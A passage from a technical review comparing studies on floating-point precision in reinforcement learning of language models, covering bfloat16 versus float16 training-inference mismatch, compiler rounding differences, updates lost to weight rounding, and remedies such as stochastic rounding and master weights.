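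π_new / μ = (π_new / π_old) × (π_old / μ)

Standard GRPO uses only the first factor. That factor is exactly 1 at the start of each update, however much the engines' probabilities differ, so clipping it does not correct the mismatch.

The usual implementations of these corrections need an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to training compute. Even a perfect correction leaves what they call the deployment gap, because it tunes the weights for the training engine, while users get their answers from the generation engine.

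### The test on 1,460 problems

To test reinforcement learning algorithms, Qi and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answer each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, 40 times. They kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. These problems were all within the model's reach but not trivial, so a sound algorithm should bring training accuracy close to 100%. They set the pass mark at about 95%.

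Before training, they measured the mismatch on other competition problems. Over whole answers, it was roughly 24 times smaller in float16 than in bfloat16, and it grew much faster with answer length in bfloat16. Rounding errors are eight times smaller in float16. If the differences between the engines shrink by the same factor, the random scatter in an answer's log-probability should shrink about 8 times, and the average drift, which depends on the square of the differences, about 64 times. The measured factor of 24 falls between the two.

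Float16 did not make the untrained model better at mathematics. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 29.9% on the AIME 2024 competition in bfloat16, 30.9% in float16 and 28.4% in float32. Any benefit in the later runs therefore had to come from training.

They trained on eight A100 chips, with 64 questions and eight answers to each per batch, and four optimizer steps per batch. To rule out a fault in one program, they used two, VeRL and Oat. In bfloat16:

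- Plain GRPO peaked at 73% training accuracy in VeRL and 84% in Oat, then collapsed.
- GRPO with truncated weights for each token lasted a little longer, peaking at 82% and 88% before it collapsed.
- GSPO, which clips one average ratio for the whole answer, stayed stable for longer than that, although it never uses the generation engine's probabilities. In VeRL its gradients became NaN after 1,200 steps.
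- GRPO with a masked weight for each whole answer did not collapse. It learned slowly and reached at most 95%.

The simplest method in the comparison, a plain policy gradient with ordinary importance sampling, beat every bfloat16 method when both engines ran in float16. It reached 99% on the training problems and 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% on AIME for the best bfloat16 method. The choice of algorithm made little difference in float16, which makes sense if the algorithms differ mainly in how they handle the mismatch.

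The mismatch also grew before each collapse. In the failing runs, some tokens got a probability near 1 in one engine and near 0 in the other, even though both engines used the same weights. Qi and colleagues suspect that something in the optimization drives the probabilities apart, but they did not find out what.

They also varied the precision of the training and generation engines separately in VeRL. With bfloat16 training, more precise generation kept the run stable for longer, and with float32 generation it did not collapse. But float32 generation was nearly three times slower. Using float16 in both engines was as fast as using bfloat16 and gave the smallest mismatch between them. This is good evidence that numerical differences caused the collapse, since the task and algorithm stayed the same.

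The advantage also held for other models. Float16 did better than bfloat16 with three algorithms on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, and rewards rose much faster in float16 on a 14-billion-parameter dense model. A LoRA run, which trained only small add-on matrices, collapsed after about 600 steps in bfloat16, and a run with OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, became unstable after about 150. Both runs were stable in float16.

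Qi and colleagues do not claim that float16 is always the best choice. They warn that it might overflow in extremely large models, as it later did in Nazemi and colleagues' largest model, but they expect engineers to solve the problem.

Float16's advantage appears in two programs, several algorithms and several models, so it is unlikely to be luck. Any single score is weaker evidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead of five percentage points amounts to one or two problems, and Qi and colleagues do not mention repeating runs with different random seeds.

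A software fault may have enlarged the mismatch in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* reports that versions of vLLM before 0.11.0 computed attention incorrectly on A100 chips. Qi and colleagues ran their main test on A100s and list vLLM 0.10.0 for their larger runs. The fault cannot be the whole explanation, because other teams have seen bfloat16 runs collapse with newer versions of vLLM on newer chips. Float16 was also more stable in Unsloth's own tests, with much smaller gradients.

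### Other teams' float16 runs

In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu tested float16 with different software. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on eight H800 chips, using SGLang to generate answers and Megatron to train. The average difference in log-probability between the two engines was 0.0122 in bfloat16 and 0.0016 in float16. They report this as a 7.7-fold reduction, which is close to the eightfold difference in rounding error between the formats.

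The float16 run also learned faster at first. Its average reward became positive after about 15 steps, compared with 30 in bfloat16. But the two runs ended within 0.03 of each other, and the bfloat16 run did not collapse. *Relax* therefore supports the claim that float16 shrinks the mismatch, but not the claim that bfloat16 training generally fails.

Another experiment in the same paper also suggests that reducing the mismatch does not help a run that is already stable. The engineers recorded which experts the generation engine chose for each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B and made the training engine use the same ones. This lowered the mismatch by about 38%, but the reward followed the same path with and without the change.

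In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) at Apple and MIT found a different benefit while studying entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. If entropy collapses during training, the model keeps producing nearly the same answers and stops discovering better ones.

In one experiment, researchers used an algorithm called DAPO to train Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model operates simulated apps. DAPO lets probabilities rise by up to 28% but fall by only 20% before clipping, which should help unlikely answers and preserve entropy, but entropy collapsed. It rose when they switched to float16 and also stopped the software from rounding the final log-probabilities to 16 bits. Each result is an average of three runs with different seeds.

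Rounding log-probabilities matters because GRPO and DAPO exponentiate their difference to get the ratio r. The exponential turns symmetric rounding errors into an upward bias. The average computed ratio is about

r × (1 + (u₁² + u₂²) / 24)

where u₁ and u₂ are the gaps between neighbouring 16-bit values at the two log-probabilities. The bias is tiny. For a token with a probability of 5%, the log-probability is about −3, where bfloat16 values are 1/64 apart, so the average ratio is only 0.002% too high. A single ratio can be off by as much as 1.6%, though, which is enough to push a token across a clipping limit. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens, and they suspect that a few pivotal tokens have a large influence on training.

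The reversal came from both changes together, so it does not show how much float16 alone contributed. Keeping the final log-probabilities in float32 is also an easy way to fix the output rounding without switching from bfloat16. After the switch to float16, a simpler algorithm that takes one step per batch scored 79% and 71% on AppWorld's two test sets with Qwen3-32B, then the best results on that benchmark.

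### A float16 run that collapsed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most direct counterexample in *Beyond Precision*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with vLLM for generation and 16 H100 chips. The bfloat16 run collapsed after about 300 steps. When they switched to float16, training collapsed in a similar way.

They argue that a fixed rounding error cannot explain the mismatch, because the mismatch depends on the weights reached during training. In the bfloat16 run, the mismatch and the size of the gradient rose together. The gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data, so they interpret its growth as noise. Cutting the learning rate from 10^-6 to 10^-7, with the same engines and format, kept the mismatch low.

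A standard calculation shows why a lower learning rate η helps. If the true gradient is g and the noise in its estimate has variance V, one step of plain gradient ascent improves the objective by roughly

η‖g‖² − (L/2)η²V

where L measures how sharply the objective curves. A tenth of the learning rate reduces the progress per step ten times and the damage from noise a hundred times. The mismatch also adds a bias, however, and the part of it that points with or against the true gradient shrinks only tenfold.

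A constant low rate would waste the early part of training, when the higher rate is safe. Zhang and colleagues noticed that answers suddenly became three to four times longer, at around step 110 in the 4B model and step 90 in an 8B model. They derived a limit on how far the mismatch can shift the gradient,

‖∇J_biased − ∇J‖ ≤ 2BΔT²

where T is the answer's length, Δ is the largest difference between the engines' probability distributions for a single token, and B limits the size of any token's gradient. Doubling the length makes this limit four times higher, because there are twice as many tokens and the later ones follow text that the two engines would have reached with increasingly different probabilities. It is a worst case, so the real error may grow more slowly.

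The proposed remedy halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of training steps before answers suddenly lengthen, or 204 steps for the 4B model and 160 for the 8B model. This schedule stabilized both models in bfloat16 and raised their best test scores. It also stabilized the 4B model in float16.

Importance sampling was less dependable. With most versions, training collapsed later but then failed more completely than in the uncorrected run. Only truncated per-token weights prevented the collapse, although training with that method had collapsed in both of Qi and colleagues' programs. The effectiveness of a correction therefore seems to depend on the setup.

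The float16 result is important, but the evidence for it is limited. It comes from one model, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how they scaled the loss or whether vLLM also ran in float16. If only the training engine changed format, it and vLLM would still have rounded differently. Qi and colleagues switched both engines to float16, and their runs on similar mathematics data, with models of 14 and 30 billion parameters, did not collapse.

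### Stable training in bfloat16

Nazemi and colleagues repeated the 1,460-problem test on newer Nvidia chips and found that bfloat16 training collapsed only when vLLM used the optimizations of TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler. Turning them off prevented the collapse and slowed each training step by less than 2%. The result held for both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B in vLLM versions 0.12 to 0.17, but they did not test later versions. Models still learned faster in float16 when the two engines gave identical probabilities, so float16 has a second advantage that does not depend on the mismatch.

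Ke and colleagues explain why a compiler could matter so much. A compiler often merges several operations into one and keeps the values between them in float32. Without a compiler, the program may round each of those values to bfloat16. If R means rounding to bfloat16, and the program applies f and then g, the two versions compute

R(g(R(f(x)))) and R(g(f(x)))

If f(x) is 1.003 and g subtracts 1, the first version gives 0 and the second gives about 0.003. Both return a bfloat16 number, so checking the stored formats would not reveal the difference.

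They trained the 1.5B model on the 1,460 problems in bfloat16 with all four combinations:

| Generation engine | Training engine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| compiled | compiled | stable |
| compiled | not compiled | collapsed |
| not compiled | compiled | collapsed |
| not compiled | not compiled | stable |

The second row is the default for vLLM and Hugging Face's training code. The last row differs only in that the generation engine rounds more often, which makes training stable because the training engine rounds in the same places. If Nazemi and colleagues also trained without a compiler, turning off the compiler in vLLM moved their setup from the second row to the last.

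Ke and colleagues then left vLLM compiled and made the training engine keep certain values in float32, as the compiled vLLM does. They found three places where the engines differed: the rotary position encoding (RoPE) together with the normalization of queries and keys, the activation function in the feed-forward layers, and the sum that enters each normalization. Aligning all three prevented collapse in four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all from the Qwen family or based on it. Aligning only the RoPE calculations also prevented collapse in every run, and slowed the training computation by 0.9% to 2.0%.

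These changes barely reduced the average mismatch. They measured it in three of the models, with the weights held fixed:

| Values kept in float32 during training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| RoPE path | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 |
| Feed-forward activation | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| All three places | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 |

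The figures are average differences in log-probability per token, multiplied by 10,000. In Qwen3-1.7B, aligning RoPE lowered the mismatch by 3.4% but still prevented the collapse. Extra precision in the feed-forward activation raised the mismatch in two of the models. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places may disturb the updates more than errors in others, but they did not test this directly.

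Zhong and colleagues removed the mismatch entirely by building a generation engine, VeXact, that uses the same model code as the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, so both engines compute identical probabilities. They compared it with vLLM using a simple algorithm that takes one step per batch and does no clipping. With vLLM, the training reward of Qwen3-30B-A3B began to decline after step 280 and fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept improving and reached 0.753. Only the generation engine differed, so the mismatch alone must have been enough to cause the decline.

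With GRPO, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B held a training reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the result depended on which engine supplied the old probabilities for GRPO's ratio. When the training engine recomputed them, the reward fell close to zero after about 1,665 steps. When vLLM supplied them, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

The second failure illustrates Qi and colleagues' deployment gap. Using vLLM's own probabilities corrects the ratio, but the gradient still improves the model as the training engine computes it. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues checked tokens after each of the first ten updates and found that 17.3% had log-probabilities that moved opposite to the direction that the reward should have produced. With VeXact, none did.

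### Whether precision is the root cause

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Their critics accept that float16 makes the mismatch smaller, but they see precision as one of several things that determine its size and effect. The experiments differ in ways that make them hard to compare directly:

| Experiment | Models | Training data | In bfloat16 | In float16 |
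|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 1.5B to 30B | 1,460 problems and larger sets | most methods collapsed in the main test | stable |
| *Relax* | 4B | not given for this test | stable | stable, faster at first |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4B | about 13,000 problems | collapsed, stable with a falling learning rate | the same |
| Nazemi and colleagues | 1.5B and 1.7B | 1,460 problems | collapsed only with the compiler on | stable with the compiler off |
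| Ke and colleagues | 1.5B to 8B | 1,460 problems, plus a larger set for one model | collapsed by default, stable when aligned | not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1.7B and 30B | 1,460 problems and a larger set | collapsed with vLLM, stable with VeXact | not tested |

Ke and colleagues also trained all four of their models in bfloat16 with identical engines, and none collapsed. This is the best evidence against calling precision the root cause. Bfloat16 rounds just as coarsely in those runs, so coarse rounding alone cannot explain the failures, though it does harm when the engines round differently.

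Raising the precision of one engine does not guarantee that it will agree with the other, and can even cause problems. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test that rewarded a model simply for writing shorter answers. Training did not converge with the default float32 setting, because the gap in precision between the two engines triggered clipping that should not have happened. But Qi and colleagues' run with bfloat16 training and float32 generation was stable, so unequal precision does not always cause trouble.

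Qi and colleagues still have a strong practical argument. Aligning two engines requires finding where they differ, which can change with the model, the chip or a software update. Ke and colleagues studied one family of models and say that others would need to be inspected separately. Float16 reduces the effect of nearly all such differences, including those that nobody has found, without slowing the computation, but the model's activations and gradients must fit within its range.

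The two explanations could both be right. A mismatch biases the updates, and biased updates may move the weights to a region where the same rounding differences change the probabilities more, which biases the next updates more. Float16 and alignment would weaken the first step of this cycle, and a lower learning rate would weaken the second. This would explain why the mismatch grows before a collapse and why such different remedies work. It would also mean that float16 could fail if the learning rate were high enough for a much smaller mismatch to grow.

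### An experiment that would decide

The most useful experiment not yet done is to repeat Zhang and colleagues' failed float16 run with training and inference engines that compute identical probabilities. If the run stays stable, the mismatch that remained between the engines under float16 caused the original failure. If it still collapses, the mismatch is not the cause in that setup, and neither more precision nor better alignment between the engines would be enough to prevent the collapse.

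A fuller version would train Qwen3-4B-Base in both formats with three pairs of engines: the default pair, a pair with the RoPE calculations aligned, and an identical pair. Each combination would run with both a constant learning rate of 10^-6 and Zhang and colleagues' falling rate. With three random seeds, that makes 36 runs. Both engines would have to use the same format in each run, and the report should include the loss scale and every skipped step so that readers don't mistake an overflow for a collapse caused by the mismatch.

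If precision is the root cause, training with the default engines should be stable in float16 and unstable in bfloat16, whatever the learning rate. If disagreement between the engines is the root cause, training with identical engines should be stable in both formats. If the learning rate is the root cause, the falling rate should prevent collapse with every pair of engines, and the constant rate should eventually cause collapse even with identical engines.

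Another test could separate float16's precision from its effect on the mismatch. Researchers could train in float16 and add small random errors to the generation engine until its average mismatch equals that of bfloat16. If training then collapses, float16 had been helping by keeping the mismatch small. If training doesn't collapse, the average size of the mismatch is the wrong thing to measure. Ke and colleagues' results make this second outcome plausible, so it would be worth adding the errors to the RoPE calculations in some runs and to the feed-forward layers in others.

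## Small weight updates that bfloat16 rounds away

Reinforcement learning takes fewer rounds to reach the same reward in float16 than in bfloat16, even when Nazemi and colleagues remove the mismatch between the two engines. The likely cause is that some weight updates are lost when the program rounds the weights to 16 bits. Reinforcement learning typically changes a weight by about a millionth per step, which for most weights is far less than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values.

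### How long an update takes to show

Suppose a weight starts at about 0.025. Near that size, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000122 apart, and neighbouring float16 values about 0.000015. Rounding to nearest gives the starting value until the total change exceeds half the spacing, which is 6.1 × 10^-5 in bfloat16 and 7.6 × 10^-6 in float16. With a learning rate of 10^-6, Adam changes the weight by about 10^-6 per step if the gradients keep pointing the same way, so the rounded weight first changes after about 61 steps in bfloat16 and 8 in float16.

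Larger weights take longer because their spacing is wider. For a weight w and a learning rate η, Hugging Face estimates the wait in bfloat16 as

steps ≈ |w| / (256η)

At a learning rate of 10^-6, this gives 391 steps for a weight of 0.1 and 3,906 for a weight of 1. The exact number can be as low as half the estimate, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two. Gradients that change direction partly cancel, which increases the number of steps needed.

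If the program keeps float32 master weights, the change is only delayed. The master weight accumulates all 61 updates, and then its bfloat16 copy moves to the next value. Without master weights, the change is lost, because each time the optimizer adds 10^-6 to the bfloat16 weight, rounding returns the weight to its previous value. After 10,000 such steps, the weight is still unchanged, although the updates add up to 0.01.

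### Training without master weights

Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, asked whether chips for training need 32-bit arithmetic units at all. They simulated training with the weights, activations, gradients and optimizer averages all in bfloat16, and compared three ways of updating the weights. These are some of their results, each an average of three runs:

| Model and task | float32 | bfloat16, round to nearest | bfloat16, stochastic rounding | bfloat16, Kahan summation |
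|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classification (accuracy) | 75.70 | 67.10 | 75.45 | 75.61 |
| BERT, comparing sentences (accuracy) | 84.26 | 77.53 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| BERT, language modelling (perplexity, lower is better) | 5.50 | 56.88 | 5.84 | 5.45 |
| DeepSpeech2, speech recognition (word error rate, lower is better) | 62.71 | 69.42 | 62.85 | 62.87 |

For each weight, Kahan summation keeps a second 16-bit number that stores what rounding removed from the last update. It adds this amount to the next update, so small updates build up until they are large enough to change the weight. The second number doubles the memory needed for the weights.

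The team kept the weights in 32 bits and left everything else in bfloat16 to find out which rounding had lowered BERT's accuracy. Accuracy on the sentence task returned to 84.34%, so rounding the weight updates had caused essentially all of the drop.

They also proved that, for plain gradient descent on a simplified problem, rounding to nearest cancels every update once the weights are within a certain distance of the best solution. Lowering the learning rate makes that distance larger, even though it normally helps training settle closer to the best solution.

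DeepMind had the same problem with Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* reports that the company trained the model with bfloat16 weights and found afterwards that many of them had not changed for many steps. It then tested four setups on a model with 417 million parameters. Bfloat16 weights with round to nearest did worst. Stochastic rounding helped but, to the team's surprise, still did worse than float32. Bfloat16 with an added float32 copy of the weights matched float32 and ran 1.4 times as fast.

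Stochastic rounding without master weights has worked better elsewhere. In a pretraining test in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), models with stochastically rounded bfloat16 weights performed close to those with float32 weights, even at the smallest batch sizes. The optimizer's averages stayed in float32.

Training without float32 master weights is still common in robotics. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 open codebases for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In nine, a default or documented recipe kept trainable weights in bfloat16 with no float32 copy. Five of the nine train only small LoRA matrices, at learning rates high enough for full-size updates to survive rounding. The other four train full weight matrices and are more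 likely to lose updates.

Singh fine-tuned two models on ten simulated tasks and tested each trained model 500 times. The bfloat16 runs followed recipes from the popular robotics library LeRobot that store most of the trainable weights in bfloat16.

| Model | Learning rate | Success with bfloat16 weights | Success with a float32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10^-4 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
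| SmolVLA, planning again every 10 actions | 10^-4 (default) | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| SmolVLA | 10^-5 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10^-5 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10^-6 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

Every run with the float32 copy beat every run without it. The gap was much wider at the lower learning rates, as expected from the arithmetic. Singh checked the runs without the copy every 100 steps, and at each check rounding had erased at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights. The problem was hard to see in the training loss. At the lower rate, π0.5 almost always failed when trained without the copy and usually succeeded when trained with it, but the final losses were 0.25 and 0.19.

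The largest gaps overstate the problem in normal use. At the lower learning rates, even the models with a float32 copy were undertrained, and at the default rates, two of the three gaps were smaller than the 10-point threshold Singh had set in advance for a large effect. Singh also compared the two kinds of storage only at the same learning rate. Losing small updates acts like a lower learning rate, so raising the rate might recover some of the lost success. That would fit the exception *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes for short fine-tuning runs with a large learning rate.

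Hugging Face saw the same dependence on the learning rate in reinforcement learning. In a test that rewarded short answers, a model with bfloat16 weights failed to learn at a learning rate of 10^-6 but learned at 10^-5. A model with float16 weights learned at 10^-6.

### Saving memory without losing the updates

The usual reason to drop master weights is memory, but a program can save much of that memory and still keep the small updates. FlashOptim, a set of optimizers that Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues describe in *FlashOptim* (2026), stores each master weight θ as a bfloat16 weight θ′ and an 8-bit correction ρ:

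ρ = round(127 × (θ − θ′) / h)

Here h is half the bfloat16 spacing at θ′. The optimizer rebuilds the master weight as θ′ + ρh/127, updates it, and splits it again. Rounding to nearest moves a weight by at most h, so the 8 bits only have to cover the range from −h to h.

At a weight of 0.025, one step of the correction is about 4.8 × 10^-7. An update of 10^-6 therefore raises ρ by 2, and the next update adds to it. An update below about 2.4 × 10^-7 would still be rounded away, so at this weight FlashOptim can preserve updates about 250 times smaller than bfloat16 alone can.

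FlashOptim also keeps gradients in 16 bits and Adam's averages in 8 bits. This reduces the memory for Adam training from 16 to 7 bytes per weight, not counting the separate 16-bit working copy that ordinary mixed precision needs. In fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, FlashOptim reduced peak memory from 175 to 113 gibibytes. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 74.98%, compared with 75.09% for the ordinary optimizer, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, where smaller updates would be a harder test for the 8-bit correction.

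### Delayed updates in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning programs keep master weights, but both engines compute with the rounded copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of the rounded weights stay unchanged at each step across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the gradients are nonzero, so zero gradients don't explain the unchanged weights. The learning rate is the main factor in how many weights change, and in these experiments rates above about 5 × 10^-6 made training unstable.

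Nazemi and colleagues measured the delay in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which they trained on the 1,460 mathematics problems with a learning rate of 10^-6 and identical probabilities in both engines. They counted how many of the rounded weights differed from the starting checkpoint in the first round, which has four optimizer steps:

| Optimizer step | Weights changed in bfloat16 | Weights changed in float16 |
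|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% | 4.65% |
| 2 | 0.77% | 6.14% |
| 3 | 1.07% | 8.49% |
| 4 | 1.16% | 9.21% |

Small weights change first. A single update of 10^-6 can change a bfloat16 weight only if the weight is below about 0.0005, while in float16 the limit is about 0.004. The median weight in this model is 0.025, so an update of this size leaves most weights unchanged in both formats, but it can change about eight times as many in float16 as in bfloat16.

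Nazemi and colleagues then simulated formats with bfloat16's 8 exponent bits and 8, 9 or 10 fraction bits. Each extra fraction bit made learning faster, and the version with 10 stayed close to float16 throughout. This is good evidence that the difference comes from precision, not from float16's narrower range or loss scaling. But more fraction bits could also help by making other calculations more accurate, so this test alone does not prove that lost updates are the cause.

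### How stochastic rounding keeps small updates

Stochastic rounding gives a more specific test, because it changes only how the program makes the bfloat16 copy of the weights. If a master weight w lies between the neighbouring bfloat16 values a and b, with a below b, the program picks

b with probability (w − a) / (b − a)

a with probability (b − w) / (b − a)

Stochastic rounding of a float32 weight w to bfloat16 gives exactly w on average. The program can do this with little computation by adding a random 16-bit number to the weight's bits and then cutting off the last 16 bits.

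For example, suppose a weight starts at the bfloat16 value 0.0250244. The next value up is 0.0251465, about 0.000122 higher. With stochastic rounding, an update of 10^-6 has a probability of 10^-6 / 0.000122, or about 0.8%, of rounding up to that value. Over 30 such updates, the probability of rounding up at least once is about 22%. If a million weights with this starting value each receive one update, about 8,200 of them round up, and the average change is still 10^-6. Round to nearest would leave all million unchanged.

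Stochastic rounding adds noise because it can move a weight by almost a full spacing, while round to nearest never moves it by more than half. Nazemi and colleagues expected this random error to do less harm than a consistent one that cancels every small update, and their results support that. Bfloat16 with stochastic rounding closely followed float16's reward curve in models with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Activations and gradients still had only seven fraction bits in those runs, so the rounding of the weights must explain most of the difference in speed.

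Both engines need to use the same rounded weights. When Nazemi and colleagues applied stochastic rounding only in the generation engine, the reward levelled off well below the level reached with float16. They recommend rounding the weights once after each optimizer step and using that copy in both engines until the next step. Stochastically rounding the weights again for every forward pass worked equally well. Stochastically rounding the gradients did not improve results further.

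DeepMind had already used this method in the Gopher tests, where the best setup kept float32 weights and rounded them stochastically for the forward pass. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a training system that does this rounding once per step.

### Comparing the three remedies

A team that keeps master weights can reduce the delay by switching to float16, raising the learning rate, or rounding stochastically. Nazemi and colleagues compared all three. They measured drift as the KL divergence between the trained and starting models, which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. Earlier research found that drift predicts how much a model forgets during this kind of training.

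| Remedy | Learning speed | Drift at the same reward | Overflow risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16, learning rate 10^-6 | faster than ordinary bfloat16 | the baseline for this comparison | real: frequent overflows in the 397-billion-parameter model |
| bfloat16, learning rate 2 × 10^-6 | similar to float16 | about 1.5 times as much at rewards above 0.7 | very low |
| bfloat16 with stochastic rounding, learning rate 10^-6 | matches float16 | close to float16 | very low |

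Stochastic rounding looks best overall because it gives float16's speed without needing loss scaling. Float16 is the simplest choice when a model fits within its range, and unlike stochastic rounding of the weights, it also reduces the mismatch between the engines. Raising the learning rate needs no new code, but it also enlarges the weight changes that rounding would not have removed. Float16 benefits from a higher rate too, and it did better than ordinary bfloat16 at every rate tested up to 8 × 10^-6.

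The drift comparison covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model and one set of problems, so the factor of 1.5 may not hold elsewhere.

### Whether the delay does lasting harm

In Nazemi and colleagues' runs, ordinary bfloat16 trailed at first on the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions, but in most cases it caught up later in training. The lost updates therefore mainly made training take longer, which can still be expensive when each round requires thousands of long answers.

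Gao and Gao (2026) report a more serious problem in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*. In their runs with Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights changed per step, and the model that generated the answers lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. In one experiment with 64 logic puzzles about who is lying, a single optimizer step raised a float32 copy's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the bfloat16 copy stayed at 19% for three steps.

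The usual check for a training-inference mismatch doesn't detect this lag because both engines use the rounded weights. On mathematics problems, the two engines' log-probabilities differed by about 0.01 per token, while the difference between the master weights and their rounded copy grew to 0.10–0.16.

Gao and Gao's remedy, Fair Cast, rounds the weights without bias and uses the same rounded copy for generation and for the loss. They compared it with rounding to nearest in 25 matched pairs of runs on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point in six, and behind in one. The average gain was 6.1 points.

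Much of that gain comes from one task. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, accuracy with round to nearest peaked at 57% and then fell to 33% on average. Three Fair Cast runs ended between 62% and 70%, though a fourth dropped to 34% in its last 15 steps. The average gain in the other 22 pairs, calculated from the published endpoints, was only about 2.5 points. Gao and Gao put the standard error of a single comparison at about 3 points for a test of 512 problems, so many of the individual gains could be due to chance.

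Their runs also differ from those of Nazemi and colleagues in ways that could make the delay look worse. Most lasted 150 steps, which left little time to catch up after a lag of 50 to 150 steps. On Nim, a game of taking stones from heaps, Fair Cast led by 10 to 30 points through step 100, but by step 150 the two methods were one point apart. This agrees with Nazemi and colleagues, who found that bfloat16 is usually slower but reaches a similar result. The zebra puzzles are the main evidence that the delay can also make training fail. In Hugging Face's much simpler test, a model with float32 master weights and bfloat16 arithmetic learned without trouble at 10^-6.

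The two teams also disagree about the alternatives. Gao and Gao correctly warn that float16 shortens the delay without removing it, but in Nazemi and colleagues' tests float16 learned as fast as stochastic rounding, so the remaining delay seems to have had little effect. Gao and Gao found that a higher learning rate closed only part of the speed gap, and two of their mathematics runs collapsed at rates of 3 × 10^-6 and above. Nazemi and colleagues matched float16 with a learning rate of only 2 × 10^-6.

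The delay helped on one task, in which Gao and Gao trained a model to work out functions on lists of numbers. With Fair Cast, the model soon began giving answers without reasoning, and its accuracy stalled at 52%. With round to nearest, it kept reasoning and reached 67%. Deliberately adding a delay to Fair Cast, by using a moving average of the master weights, raised accuracy to 71%.

Saving the final weights in a different format can also make the model perform worse. The gradients are computed with the rounded weights, but the optimizer updates the master weights, which can drift a long way before the rounded copy changes. In one of Gao and Gao's programming runs with round to nearest, the final weights scored 58.5% when saved in bfloat16 and 16.5% when saved in float16, which kept small changes that the model had never used during training. In five of the nine runs they checked, the master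 weights scored at least 12 points below the bfloat16 copy at some stage. Anyone who trains this way should test the exact format they plan to release.

The unchanged weights are an advantage for some purposes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes a method that sends only the changed weights to the generation engine, which cuts that traffic more than a hundredfold and still gives the engine an exact copy of the rounded model. Fair Cast changes 2% to 15% of the weights per step, so the same method would save 5 to 30 times less.

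### Why pretraining suffers less

Pretraining uses much higher learning rates than the 10^-6 common in reinforcement learning. OPT-175B's peak rate was 0.00012, 120 times as high. An update of that size is about equal to the bfloat16 spacing at a weight of 0.025. Half that spacing is enough to change the rounded weight, so it changes after one step instead of the 61 needed at 10^-6.

Many updates are smaller than the learning rate, which usually falls during pretraining, so some changes still take many steps to show. With master weights, even a delay of a few hundred steps is short in a run of 100,000 steps, though it is longer than most of Gao and Gao's runs. Without master weights, the higher learning rate is not enough to prevent lost updates. Gopher lost updates during pretraining, and in Singh's fine-tuning runs at a learning rate of 10^-4, close to OPT's, rounding still erased most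 updates.
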